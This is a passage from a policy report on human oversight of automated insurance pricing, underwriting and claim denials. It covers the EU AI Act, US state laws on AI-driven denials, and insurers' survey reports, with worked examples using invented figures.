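Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each premium. For quotes produced in a second, it seems sufficient to have a person monitor the system who can suspend a rating factor or take the model offline. An applicant who is refused automatically may separately have the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR.

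Article 26 applies to deployers, the companies that use a system, so an insurer that builds its own model has both sets of duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. They must also tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Telling applicants could have a large effect, because customers who do not know that a model was involved have little reason to question its data.

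Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires insurers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system for pricing or risk assessment in life and health insurance. Most private companies are exempt from this duty. The insurer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. It must send the results to the supervising authority. Under the 2026 amendments, it may refer to or reuse parts of its data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire.

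The assessment could easily become a form that somebody fills in once, so it matters how the insurer rates harm. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Insurers would do well to copy it, since adding scores together can hide a severe harm to a few people.

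### Motor and home insurance outside the class

Ruth's price model is not high-risk under the AI Act, whatever it does, because the Commission's draft explicitly excludes motor and home insurance. This exclusion is hard to defend if the concern is access to essential services. Drivers must have liability cover, and mortgage lenders commonly require buildings insurance, so a refusal can stop someone from driving or buying a house.

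European actuaries have objected to the boundary from within the industry. In its *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe asked for high-impact cases to be explicitly included, such as compulsory motor liability insurance and decisions that use shared fraud databases, with a human in the loop as a safeguard. One insurer's mistaken entry in a shared fraud database can lead several others to refuse the same person.

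There are reasons for the narrower class. Life and health insurers use medical data, and a refusal may leave a family without an income or a patient without treatment. Several EU countries also have a route to compulsory motor cover for drivers whom insurers have turned down. In France, a public body can require an insurer to accept the driver and sets the premium. Home and motor insurers must still follow insurance law and the GDPR, and under EIOPA's Opinion they should match their controls to the impact on customers. However, these routes to motor cover help little if drivers cannot afford the premium.

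The better objection to the class is that it sorts models by insurance product. It includes a life insurer's model that changes premiums by 1% but excludes a motor insurer's model that refuses every driver in a poor district. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarizes a later response in which the same association asked the Commission to consider the substance of the risk instead of the product's legal form. The association also wanted classification to depend on autonomy and human oversight, and the definition of AI to exclude traditional techniques such as generalized linear models.

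The association's requests do not fit together well. It argued against classifying systems by statistical complexity, then proposed an exemption for simple statistics. That exemption would exclude Ruth's price model, which should count as high-risk under the test of autonomy. Exempting systems because they have human oversight would also be circular, since the high-risk classification creates the duty of oversight. Elsewhere in its draft, the Commission gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose algorithm sets drivers' pay. Humans formally oversee the system, but appeals rarely change the result, and it is still high-risk.

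The association has a better case for its request that an actuary's formal sign-off count as meaningful human oversight. For prices, a competent actuary who tests the model by segment is the most useful reviewer an insurer has. For refusals, the sign-off is not enough, because an actuary can confirm that applicants with a certain prescription die earlier on average but won't discover that the pharmacy recorded the prescription under the wrong person's name.

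Moving motor and home insurance into the high-risk class would require an impact assessment, a notice to applicants and trained people with the authority to stop the model. It would not require a person to review Ruth's quote, since Article 14 does not require that for life insurance, which is already in the class. The added requirements seem worth their cost for compulsory cover.

### Accelerated life underwriting

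Life insurers traditionally asked applicants for a medical examination with blood and urine samples, and sometimes for a doctor's report, which could take weeks. In accelerated underwriting, a model or a set of rules uses data to select which applicants can skip the examination. This is common in the United States, where insurers can quickly obtain prescription histories, driving records and past insurance applications. Accelerated underwriting also combines automatic decisions with case-level review and a good method of testing, so this section follows it step by step through an example in which all the figures are invented.

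An insurer receives 10,000 applications, in which applicants answer questions about their health. The system compares the answers with outside data and gives each applicant who looks healthy a provisional risk class, which determines the premium. Someone who denies having diabetes but collects insulin every month does not get a provisional risk class.

The system classifies 6,000 people as eligible to skip the examination and refers the other 4,000 to an underwriter. The underwriter may accept an applicant based on the file, ask for an examination, or refuse. A referral takes more of the applicant's time, but it is much safer than an automatic refusal when a case is in doubt, because it leads to a decision based on better evidence.

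Before the system accepts the 6,000, it picks 300 of them at random and sends them through full underwriting anyway. These are random holdouts. The other 5,700 get their policies at once. The underwriters who handle the holdouts should not see the provisional class, because they might simply agree with it. Afterwards, the insurer compares the class each person received from the underwriter with the one the model had assigned:

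| Result of full underwriting | Holdouts | Estimate for the 5,700 accepted automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 255 | 4,845 |
| Worse class: the model's price was too low | 36 | 684 |
| Refusal: the model should not have accepted | 6 | 114 |
| Better class: the model's price was too high | 3 | 57 |

The misclassification rate is 45 out of 300, or 15%. Insurers share results like these with the reinsurers that carry part of the risk, but individual companies seldom publish them, so outsiders can rarely say how accurate a particular programme is. A single rate is also a poor guide because it combines errors that harm different parties. Of the 45 errors here, 42 cost the insurer money and three cost the customer money. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate of overcharging precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between about a dozen and 165 customers.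 An insurer therefore needs a larger sample to check for harm to customers than to check whether it is losing money.

Some applicants in the holdout group will refuse the examination and buy from a competitor. If those hiding health problems are more likely to leave, the people who remain will look healthier than the 5,700 are. The insurer should report how many dropped out, because a rate based on 300 completed cases is better evidence than the same rate based on 180.

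After policies are in force, the insurer audits some of them by ordering the customers' medical records. This requires no examination, so customers can't avoid the audit by declining one, and it is less trouble for them. But records show only what a doctor wrote down, so a smoker who never sees a doctor will pass the audit.

Audits after a policy is issued also matter to customers whose price was too low. If the price was too low because of a false answer, US life insurers can generally contest the policy during its first two years. An insurer that finds the problem in the third month can ask about it while the customer is alive to explain. Without an audit, the insurer may not check the records until the family makes a claim, and by then nobody may know whether the customer lied or misunderstood the question.

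Holdouts drawn from accepted applicants can't reveal healthy people whom the model turned away. If the system only refers doubtful cases to underwriters, they will find many of those errors in their normal work. If it refuses people automatically, the insurer also needs to send a random sample of refusals for full underwriting. The insurer has less commercial reason to pay for this sample, because wrongly refusing a healthy applicant never shows up as a loss in its accounts.

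### Refusals and the discretion to override them

Refusals have most of the features that make case-level review worthwhile. They are few compared with quotes, they can cause serious harm, and the decisive fact is often specific to the person, such as a prescription that was for a relative or a suspected cancer that turned out to be benign. A refusal can also affect later applications, because many forms ask whether another insurer has ever refused cover.

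The worry is that discretion brings back the unequal treatment that a fixed rule avoids. Human underwriters do not always agree on the same file, and one who can make exceptions may make them for applicants who write confidently or remind the underwriter of a friend. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and accepts 800 from group A and 760 from group B. Underwriters review every refusal. They overturn 40 of the 200 in group A but only 12 of the 240 in group B, although the files are equally strong:

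Before review: 76% ÷ 80% = 0.95

After review: 77.2% ÷ 84% ≈ 0.92

The review leaves nobody in either group worse off, and 52 people have cover they would not have had without it. But group B's acceptance rate is now further behind group A's, and a regulator who tested only the model would not see why. The insurer has to test the model's output, the overrides and the final decisions separately for discrimination.

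Narrowing what reviewers may do makes more sense than removing them, which would restore the ratio of 0.95 by refusing 52 people again. Reviewers can correct facts, obtain missing evidence and apply written medical guidelines, and they record which of these changed the result. They can't accept or refuse someone on a general impression. A reviewer should need a second signature to make a decision worse for the applicant than the model recommended, since the purpose of the review is to protect people from wrong refusals. Reviewers may still show bias in which files they follow up with a phone call and which they only glance at, but the insurer can measure this by comparing how long they spend on each group.

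Discretion is much less useful in pricing. If an underwriter thinks a premium is too high for one city driver, it is probably too high for other city drivers too, and a private discount would help only the one who complained. A refused applicant's file also sometimes points to a general fault. If 30 of the 52 overturned refusals involved the same blood-pressure medicine, which doctors also prescribe for migraine, the insurer should change the rule and write to the people it has already refused under it.

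## Human decisions on claim denials

A driver refused by one insurer can apply to another, but a customer whose claim is denied has already had the accident or the operation, and no other insurer will pay for it. Lawmakers have mostly responded by allowing software to approve a claim by itself but requiring a person to make any decision to deny one. Several US states have made this the law for health insurance, and Florida and New Jersey have considered it for home and car insurance.

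The rule requires a person to decide denials but not payments because a wrong denial costs the customer money, while the insurer bears the cost of a wrong payment. But many results fall between full payment and denial, and much of the rule's effect on customers depends on how it treats those.

### What the rule changes in a claims department

Suppose Ruth Keller's insurer receives 8,000 claims a month. Its software pays 5,000 of them at once and sends 2,200 to adjusters, because the sums are large or the facts are unclear. It denies the other 800, and nobody at the insurer reads them. Under the asymmetric rule the 5,000 payments go out as before, but adjusters have to decide the 800:

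2,200 + 800 = 3,000 claims a month, or 36% more work

At €25 a review, this costs €20,000 a month. If 4% of the denials are wrong and adjusters correct 60% of those, about 19 customers a month receive money they would otherwise have had to fight for. Some people with tiny claims also gain, because paying a €20 claim costs the insurer less than the €25 review required to deny it.

The rule also makes the alternatives to a denial more attractive to insurers. The software can pay part of a claim, ask for another document or leave the claim with an investigator, and the insurer keeps some or all of the money, at least for a while, without denying the claim. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a team that tunes the software to lower handling costs would find that document requests cost less than denials.

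| What the software does | What happens to the customer | Does a rule limited to "denials" apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the whole claim | Receives nothing | Yes |
| Pays for a bumper but not for the rear light | Receives part of the money | Only if a partial denial counts |
| Estimates €1,850 for a €2,900 repair | Receives too little, in what looks like an approval | No |
| Asks for receipts and closes the claim after 14 days | Receives nothing | Doubtful, since the software never judged the claim |
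| Sends the claim to a fraud investigator | Waits five weeks | No |

### Health insurance rules

American health insurers often check whether treatment is medically necessary. They call this utilization review, and it can happen before treatment, during a hospital stay or afterwards. Most state laws on automated denials apply only to utilization review.

California's SB 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), has been in force since January 2025. Maryland's HB 820 took effect in October 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* applies from January 2026, and Arizona's HB 2175 from July 2026. Georgia's SB 444 follows in January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), which reports a law firm's survey. Since January 2024, a federal rule has covered Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that older and disabled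 Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare cover.

| Law | What software may not decide alone | Who must decide | What that person must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | To deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances |
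| Texas SB 815 | That care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | An appropriate physician, dentist or other provider, under older Texas law | Special circumstances that may justify departing from the usual criteria, also under older law |
| Maryland HB 820 | To deny, delay or modify care | A physician or a panel that includes one, under older law | The new law instead requires the software to use the patient's own history and circumstances |
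| Arizona HB 2175 | To deny a claim or prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity | The insurer's medical director | The individual case, with independent judgement and without relying solely on another source's recommendation |
| Georgia SB 444 | To issue an adverse determination | A qualified reviewer, with a clinical peer | The clinical peer's judgement, which AI may not supersede |
| Medicare Advantage rule | To refuse care fully or partly on grounds of medical necessity | A physician or other professional with expertise in that kind of care | Coverage criteria, the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes |

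California's law probably allows automatic approvals, though it distinguishes them from denials less clearly than the others do. One sentence says that only a licensed professional may make "a determination of medical necessity", which, read alone, would include approvals. But that sentence refers back to an older rule about denials and modifications, and the statute elsewhere lets any of the plan's reviewers approve a request.

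Most of these states require a doctor to review a denial only if it is based on medical necessity, which leaves a large gap. Suppose a plan covers 20 physiotherapy sessions a year, and its software rejects the bill for the 20th because the clinic sent an earlier bill twice and the software counted both. No doctor has to review that denial, because it doesn't depend on whether the patient needed physiotherapy. The patient still owes as much as after a medical denial.

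Texas lawmakers changed their approach twice. Their original bill only stopped insurers from using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care, so an insurer might have complied by adding one other reason. A later draft banned automated systems from suggesting a denial or helping with one in any way. The version lawmakers passed forbids using such a system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination".

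Since lawmakers dropped the ban on suggestions, the law seems to let software recommend a denial as long as a doctor really decides. If the doctor follows every recommendation without opening the file, the software should count as "partly" making the decision, for much the same reason that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision in the EU. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect a reviewer's use of these systems at any time, according to the Texas Legislature's official analysis, and could look for this practice. However, the law exempts administrative support and fraud detection, according to the same analysis, so a fraud score that delays a claim for weeks is probably allowed.

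California deals with delay more thoroughly. A plan may ask only for information it reasonably needs. Once it has that information, it has five business days to decide an ordinary request, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. A plan that can't decide in time must tell the patient and the provider in writing what is missing and when it expects to decide, so it can't lawfully let its software allow a request to lapse without notice. Repeated requests for documents could still postpone the deadline, because it is counted from when the information arrives.

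In February 2024, the federal agency in charge of Medicare Advantage explained how the rule applies to algorithms. Plans may use them but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances, so an algorithm that relies on a larger data set instead does not comply. The agency gave the example of software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, a use at issue in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. A plan may not end care because the predicted number of days has passed, and must reassess the patient first. The agency later proposed further safeguards for AI but left them out of its April 2025 final rule.

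More states are setting rules for AI in health insurance. PYMNTS reports that Iowa has allowed AI in prior authorization under certain conditions since July 2026. Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee health plans in September (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A state that buys insurance for its own staff can write such conditions into the contract without passing a new statute for everyone else.

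### The Florida and New Jersey bills

Florida came close to adopting a much broader rule. The final text of HB 527, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), covered workers' compensation, most other insurance and health maintenance organizations (health plans that members pay in advance for their care). Under the bill, software could recommend denying a claim, denying part of it or reducing a payment, but a "qualified human professional" had to make the decision.

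Whenever AI assisted with a claim, that person would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the software, review the accuracy of the software's output, and determine that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower. The first duty is stricter than California's duty to consider the file. To keep the analysis independent, an insurer would probably have had to hide the software's recommendation until the adjuster had recorded a view, and give the adjuster the original documents instead of an AI summary. But "qualified" only meant that the person had the authority to adjust or deny the claim, so a new adjuster with that authority could have denied a claim about a cracked foundation without knowing anything about foundations.

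An earlier version of the bill also covered algorithms, which the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes as mathematical processes that use set rules, but the final text left them out. A person would still have had to make every denial, but the duty of independent analysis would have applied only if an AI or machine learning system had assisted. Adjusters could have approved denials based on a fixed rule with much less work, even though the customer loses the same amount either way.

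The House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate's Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026). A companion bill, SB 202, died in another committee the same day (Florida Senate, 2025), leaving Florida without such a rule. A similar proposal had failed the year before (Florida Senate, *CS/SB 794*, 2025).

Michael Yaworsky, Florida's insurance commissioner, had asked only that insurers disclose their use of AI, that regulators be able to audit it, and that companies have a human in the loop who understands the system (Saunders, 2025, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*). That person could be overseeing the model as a whole, so this might not result in a human reviewing any particular denial.

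New Jersey's bill, A5494, is narrower and still pending. It would stop insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a homeowner, motor or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). On 16 November, an Assembly committee advanced a bill on AI and insurance claims, probably A5494 (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*). To become law, A5494 would need the approval of both chambers and the governor. If "deny" covers only a complete refusal, an insurer could still let software cut a $20,000 flood claim to $2,000.

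When a penalty applies per violation, the total depends on how violations are counted. An insurer that sends 800 automated denials risks up to $4 million if each letter is a separate violation, but only $5,000, barely enough to pay for a week of reviews, if the whole practice counts as one.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against restrictive state AI laws in December 2025, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

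State insurance rules are better protected from federal override than state rules in most other fields. Hillary Cassel, the lawyer and state representative who sponsored Florida's HB 527, told colleagues that the order would not block the bill because a federal law, the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, leaves insurance to the states. Under the Act, a federal statute does not displace a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless it specifically relates to insurance. The Act also weakens the argument that a state rule burdens interstate trade, since Congress has consented to state regulation. An insurer could still challenge a rule on other constitutional grounds.

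Congress can change this at any time. Rozen and Shepardson (2026) report in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* that a draft released by two House members in June 2026 would prohibit states from regulating the development of AI. That ban should not apply to a requirement that a doctor decide denials, because the requirement regulates how insurers use AI, whoever developed it.

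Older federal laws limit the state rules far more. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA, a 1974 law on employee benefits, generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law, and they cover most Americans with insurance through work. Federal rules require such a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgement, but not before the first denial. Medicare Advantage plans are also mostly exempt from state rules, though they must follow Medicare's own rule on reviewing denials. Two patients in Los Angeles with the same insurer's name on their cards can therefore have different rights to a doctor's decision.

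### Severity, individual circumstances and accountability

The best reason to require a person to decide claim denials is that a wrong denial can cause severe harm. If an insurer wrongly denies cancer treatment, a successful appeal six months later may come too late, and no payment makes up for that. Close decisions that could do this much harm need a human in the loop. This argument supports the health laws well, but it supports Florida's bill less consistently, because the bill would have required adjusters to do the same independent analysis for a broken window as for a house that had burned down.

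The argument that software can't account for individual circumstances is now less convincing. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's SB 1120, said that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs", according to the Mountain View Voice. That was a fair description of software that compares a patient with averages, but a current language model can read a 300-page medical file and may find the note that a hurried doctor would miss. It still matters whether the decision uses the facts of the case, including facts that are not in the file. California and Maryland sensibly require this of the software as well as relying on a person. A doctor can learn something new by telephoning the patient's surgeon, but not by reading only the software's summary.

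Supporters also want somebody to be accountable. *A Bill for an Act Relating to Insurance* (2026), introduced in the Hawaii Legislature in January, warns of errors and unfair discrimination when insurers rely on AI without "appropriate human accountability". The insurer is legally responsible for a wrong denial whether or not a person made it, so human sign-off adds little for a customer who sues, but it can help more before a lawsuit. In California, a written denial to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The treating doctor can call that person, explain, for example, why the standard treatment failed, and perhaps settle the matter in ten minutes.

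Florida's bill would have given customers an email address, a telephone number and an identifier in place of the decision-maker's name, along with a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. The contact details are useful, but every lawful denial would have carried the same statement, so customers could not have learned from it how carefully anyone had looked at their claims. Even a named person can approve denials in bulk, as patients have accused Cigna's doctors of doing.

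### The insurers' objections

#### Cost

Associated Industries of Florida (AIF), a business lobby, opposed HB 527 because it would add documentation, disclosure and manual review requirements to existing rules. AIF said in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that these requirements would reduce the efficiency AI provides and could raise costs. The legislature's staff called the cost to insurers "indeterminate", and AIF had no figure either.

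For Ruth's insurer, the reviews cost €20,000 a month, or €2.50 for each claim it receives. If the average denied claim is €3,000, the 19 corrected denials are worth about €57,600 to customers. Adjusters also overturn about four correct denials, which costs the insurer about €11,500, but the rule is still clearly worthwhile. If the average denied claim is only €150, customers recover less than €3,000 and the cost objection is correct. But in health insurance, the size of a claim is a poor guide to the harm of denying it. Refusing a €40 inhaler can put someone in hospital, so the health laws are right to have no minimum amount.

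#### Delay

Saunders reports that three insurance associations told Florida lawmakers the bill could make it harder to resolve claims quickly. The bill wouldn't slow claims that the software pays in full, because it didn't require a person to approve them. It also wouldn't obviously harm people whose claims the software would have denied. They would wait a few days for an adjuster, but those who are owed money may get it without an appeal.

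The customers at real risk are the 2,200 whose claims already go to adjusters. If the team can handle 2,200 claims a month and the insurer hires nobody, the backlog grows by 800 every month. After three months, 2,400 claims are unfinished, which is more than a month's work. The insurer can prevent this by hiring, so the problem is partly the cost objection again, but trained adjusters are hard to find right after a hurricane.

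The associations could also have pointed out that HB 527 didn't define "reduce a claim payment". Ruth's insurer subtracted her €300 excess from the repair estimate, as her policy required. If that counted as a reduction, a person would have to decide nearly every motor claim, and instant payment would end. Lawmakers presumably meant a payment below what the policy provides or the customer claims. The bill gave state officials the power to write detailed rules, and one sentence there about excesses would have settled the question.

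#### Duplication

Insurers also argue that existing law already deals with unfair claims handling, and in health insurance they are largely right. According to a California Assembly analysis, state law already provided for licensed physicians and other competent professionals to decide on medical necessity. Long before SB 815, insurers in Texas could use screening criteria only to approve treatment and had to refer denials to a doctor or another provider. Rules that treat denials more strictly than approvals are therefore older than the current software. The new laws mainly remove the argument that software may make decisions that an unqualified employee may not.

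For home and motor claims, the objection is weaker. The Florida House's staff found that the state's insurance code did not regulate insurers' use of AI, although property insurers must keep a claims-handling manual. Insurers could meet such duties, which concern how they treat customers, without having a person decide denials. New Jersey's insurance department had already adopted the NAIC's guidance on AI, according to *New Jersey Adopts NAIC Protocol for Use of AI in Insurance*, an alert from the law firm Anderson Kill. That guidance lets insurers decide whether a person reviews denials.

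It is also hard to argue that a human-review requirement is both redundant and costly. When New Hampshire considered a similar bill, representatives of Anthem and Cigna told lawmakers that they did not deny claims solely on AI output, according to Citizen Portal. If so, requiring people to make these decisions would cost the two companies little beyond the paperwork. Their request that the wording not conflict with procedures the state already regulates was more reasonable.

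### Approvals that pay too little

The asymmetric rule would not have helped Ruth, because her insurer's software approved her claim and underpaid it by €1,050. Even Florida's bill, which covered reduced payments, would probably not have applied, because Ruth had sent photographs without asking for a particular sum. If she had sent the garage's bill for €2,900 and the software had allowed only €1,850, the bill would have required a person to decide. Her protection would have depended on whether she or the insurer named a figure first, regardless of how much she lost.

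Losses of this kind can be larger than those from denials. Suppose, as in the earlier example of sampling, that 8% of the 5,000 automatic payments are too low, and that the average shortfall is €500:

Low payments: 400 × €500 = €200,000 a month

Wrong denials: 32 × €3,000 = €96,000 a month

More than two thirds of the money customers lose is in claims the insurer approved, but having adjusters check all 5,000 payments would cost €125,000 a month. Adjusters would have the same photographs as the automated system, which don't show a bent beam. If they found a fifth of the shortfalls, customers would recover €40,000.

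Ruth needs an easy way to ask for more money once the garage has taken the bumper off. The insurer can label its first payment an estimate, let the garage submit the extra cost directly, and make sure that accepting the payment doesn't close the claim. If the software then proposes to refuse the additional €1,050, a person should decide, because there is now a definite sum in dispute and new evidence about it. An asymmetric rule that covers partial denials would require a person to make that decision.

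An insurer can also reverse an approval. It might pay a claim automatically, have a second system audit it six months later, and demand the money back. By then the customer has spent the money, so the demand can do more harm than an immediate denial. California's statute covers reviews after treatment as well as before, but a rule for home and motor claims that mentions only denials and reduced payments might not cover demands for repayment.

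The rule can also be too broad. If a customer claims €80 for a phone stolen a month after the policy ended, an adjuster will almost always confirm the denial. The software could have the wrong date, perhaps because the insurer credited a renewal payment to somebody else's account, but the customer is more likely than the adjuster to know that. A letter giving the end date and a one-click way to request human review would let customers get most such errors corrected at a fraction of the cost. For small property claims, the effect on customers justifies this approach better than it justifies compulsory review.

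Judging human review by its effect on customers supports a wider rule than most states have adopted for claims whose denial could cause serious harm. A person should decide whenever the customer would get less than they asked for or the insurer would close the claim unpaid, including for a missing document. Delays should be limited by deadlines instead, because they involve no single decision for a person to review. Some states already treat a request for prior authorization as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. This gives insurers a reason to hire enough reviewers, but it could be expensive in fraud cases, where an investigation may legitimately take five weeks.

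## What insurers report about their own human review

Laws that require a person to make denial decisions apply mainly to American health plans. Elsewhere, insurers largely choose which decisions their employees review, and most public evidence about those choices comes from insurers' own survey answers and statements. In surveys, insurers generally report that people oversee their models, but they reveal much less about how often an employee examines a customer's case.

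### European insurers

EIOPA's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) draws on a survey of 209 insurers from 22 countries. National supervisors distributed it in the second quarter of 2023, aiming to reach insurers with at least 60% of the premiums in each country. Half of the respondents in non-life insurance used AI, as did 24% in life insurance. Another 30% in non-life and 39% in life expected to start within three years. These figures describe 2022, before most insurers had tried generative AI, and leave out companies that skipped the question.

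According to the report's summary, AI was "most often used with human oversight". The summary gives no percentage and doesn't define oversight, so an insurer whose adjusters approve every claim and one whose analysts read a monthly chart could both have reported it. The summary also says the board was most often the one to approve high-impact uses. This is review of the model, and it can happen years before a customer makes a claim.

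The companies had built most of their AI in-house and mainly used simpler, easier-to-explain models, which should have made the AI easier to check. Digital channels brought in only 19% of non-life premiums and 9% of life premiums, so people took part in most sales. But a broker who reads a price from a screen hasn't reviewed it, and usually couldn't change it.

Supervisors again distributed EIOPA's next survey, on generative AI, but any insurer could fill it in online until 15 July 2025 (EIOPA, 2025). EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 companies in 25 countries. They account for an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents used generative AI and 23% planned to within three years. Most were still at the proof-of-concept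 stage.

In its announcement of the results, EIOPA (2026) praised insurers for "maintaining strong human oversight", again without a figure. It also presented their focus on internal processes as a sign of caution. Of the reported uses, 64% were back-end tools and 36% were customer-facing tools such as chatbots. But the back-end group includes assistants for underwriters and tools that extract data from medical reports, and extraction errors can cause claimants to lose their benefits. The split therefore shows who sees a tool's output, which is a poor measure of how directly the tool affects customers.

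Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a summary for the law firm RPC, describe the human in the loop as "a core principle" for respondents, who were reluctant to let AI agents deal freely with customers. Insurers' main worry was that models would invent facts. To catch this, many log the instructions a model receives and the text it produces, and check outputs for consistency. Logs help if a customer complains, but an insurer can keep them without any employee reading them.

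### British financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ask about autonomy in more detail, but they survey insurers together with banks. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) drew on 118 firms, only 19 of them insurers. Tech Monitor reports that 95% of the insurers used AI, or 18 of the 19.

Respondents reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, and 24% of those uses were semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. A semi-autonomous system makes a range of decisions alone but involves people when a decision is critical or ambiguous. The firm decides what counts as critical, but a €300 payment may matter more to the customer waiting for it than a €50,000 payment does to the insurer.

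The regulators published their next survey, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, and the 105 that completed the full version answered questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results:

| How firms used agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| To support people's decisions | 80% |
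| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy, where a person approves certain actions | 22% |
| With broad autonomy and limited human involvement in real time | 2% |

A firm could report several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 46% matters more for customers than the 2%, which is the most striking figure but amounts to about two firms. Ruth Keller's insurer paid her claim because it met three conditions set in advance. An agent that applied the same conditions would be acting within predefined rules, and nobody would need to approve the payment. An agent with low autonomy in this sense has little freedom to choose, but its decisions may still get no human review.

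No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as making payments or approving customer outcomes. That figure excludes older software, which can also settle a claim without a person. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses.

Almost every firm (94%) had a company-wide AI policy, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Asking only about policies would have made oversight look nearly universal. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and a third of respondents named limited transparency as an obstacle to using such systems.

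### Motor, home, life and health insurance in the United States

The NAIC's surveys are the most useful for distinguishing between types of insurance and types of decision. State regulators used their powers to examine companies to survey larger insurers, so the responses didn't come only from companies eager to take part.

| Insurance | Report published | Companies | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
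| Motor | December 2022 | 193 | 88% used it, planned to or were exploring it |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% used it, planned to or were exploring it |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% used it, planned to or were exploring it |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 84% already used it |

The first three percentages include companies that had not yet used AI, so the health figure isn't directly comparable to them. The motor figures are also several years old and predate AI agents.

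Insurers had to state whether each use was automated, augmented or supportive, the same distinction used in the NAIC's evaluation questionnaire. Asking this is much better than asking whether "human oversight" exists, but the answers describe how a company designed its process, not how often reviewers disagree with the model.

Among motor insurers, 70% reported AI in claims, 27% in rating (setting prices) and 18% in underwriting. Among home insurers, 54% reported it in claims, 35% in rating and 47% in underwriting. Home underwriters can use image models to assess a roof's condition from an aerial photograph.

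The surveys' definition of AI left out generalized linear models, such as the one that priced Ruth's policy. Her insurer could have answered that it used no AI in rating, even though no employee looked at its quotes. The surveys therefore understate automation most in pricing, where case-level review is also rarest, and they don't establish that motor insurers had automated claims far more than prices.

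That matters when the insurer's own commercial choice causes the harm. Andres Lehtmets, in a newsletter on insurance supervision, reports that the Dutch regulator found higher profit margins on loyal customers than on newer ones at almost half of non-life insurers, and that Germany's regulator found similar patterns. A pricing committee may have carefully examined and approved a model that produces such margins, and the insurer could then truthfully report human oversight in a survey.

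### Where named insurers require a person

Company statements are more specific than surveys, though insurers usually publish them to impress customers, investors or regulators.

#### Lemonade

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mostly through an app, has promoted automatic payment more than almost any other company. In late 2016 its claims bot, AI Jim, ran fraud checks and paid for a stolen coat in three seconds. In the prospectus for its 2020 stock market listing, the company wrote that the bot paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention, and employees handled the rest.

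A year later Lemonade posted on Twitter that its AI looked for signs of fraud, including non-verbal cues, in the videos customers record when they make a claim. Many readers took this to mean that software was judging people by their faces. The company deleted the posts, denied using physical features to assess claims, and said it never let AI reject claims or cancel policies.

The two accounts seem to conflict, since the prospectus mentioned claims declined without a person. Both could be accurate if a fixed rule made those refusals, for example because the loss was smaller than the customer's excess, and Lemonade did not regard that rule as AI. Whether a fixed rule or AI refuses a claim makes little difference to the customer. Lemonade would have answered "no" to a survey that asked only whether AI denied claims. It might also have answered "no" if asked whether a person examined every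 denial, although its reassurance implied that one did.

#### Allianz

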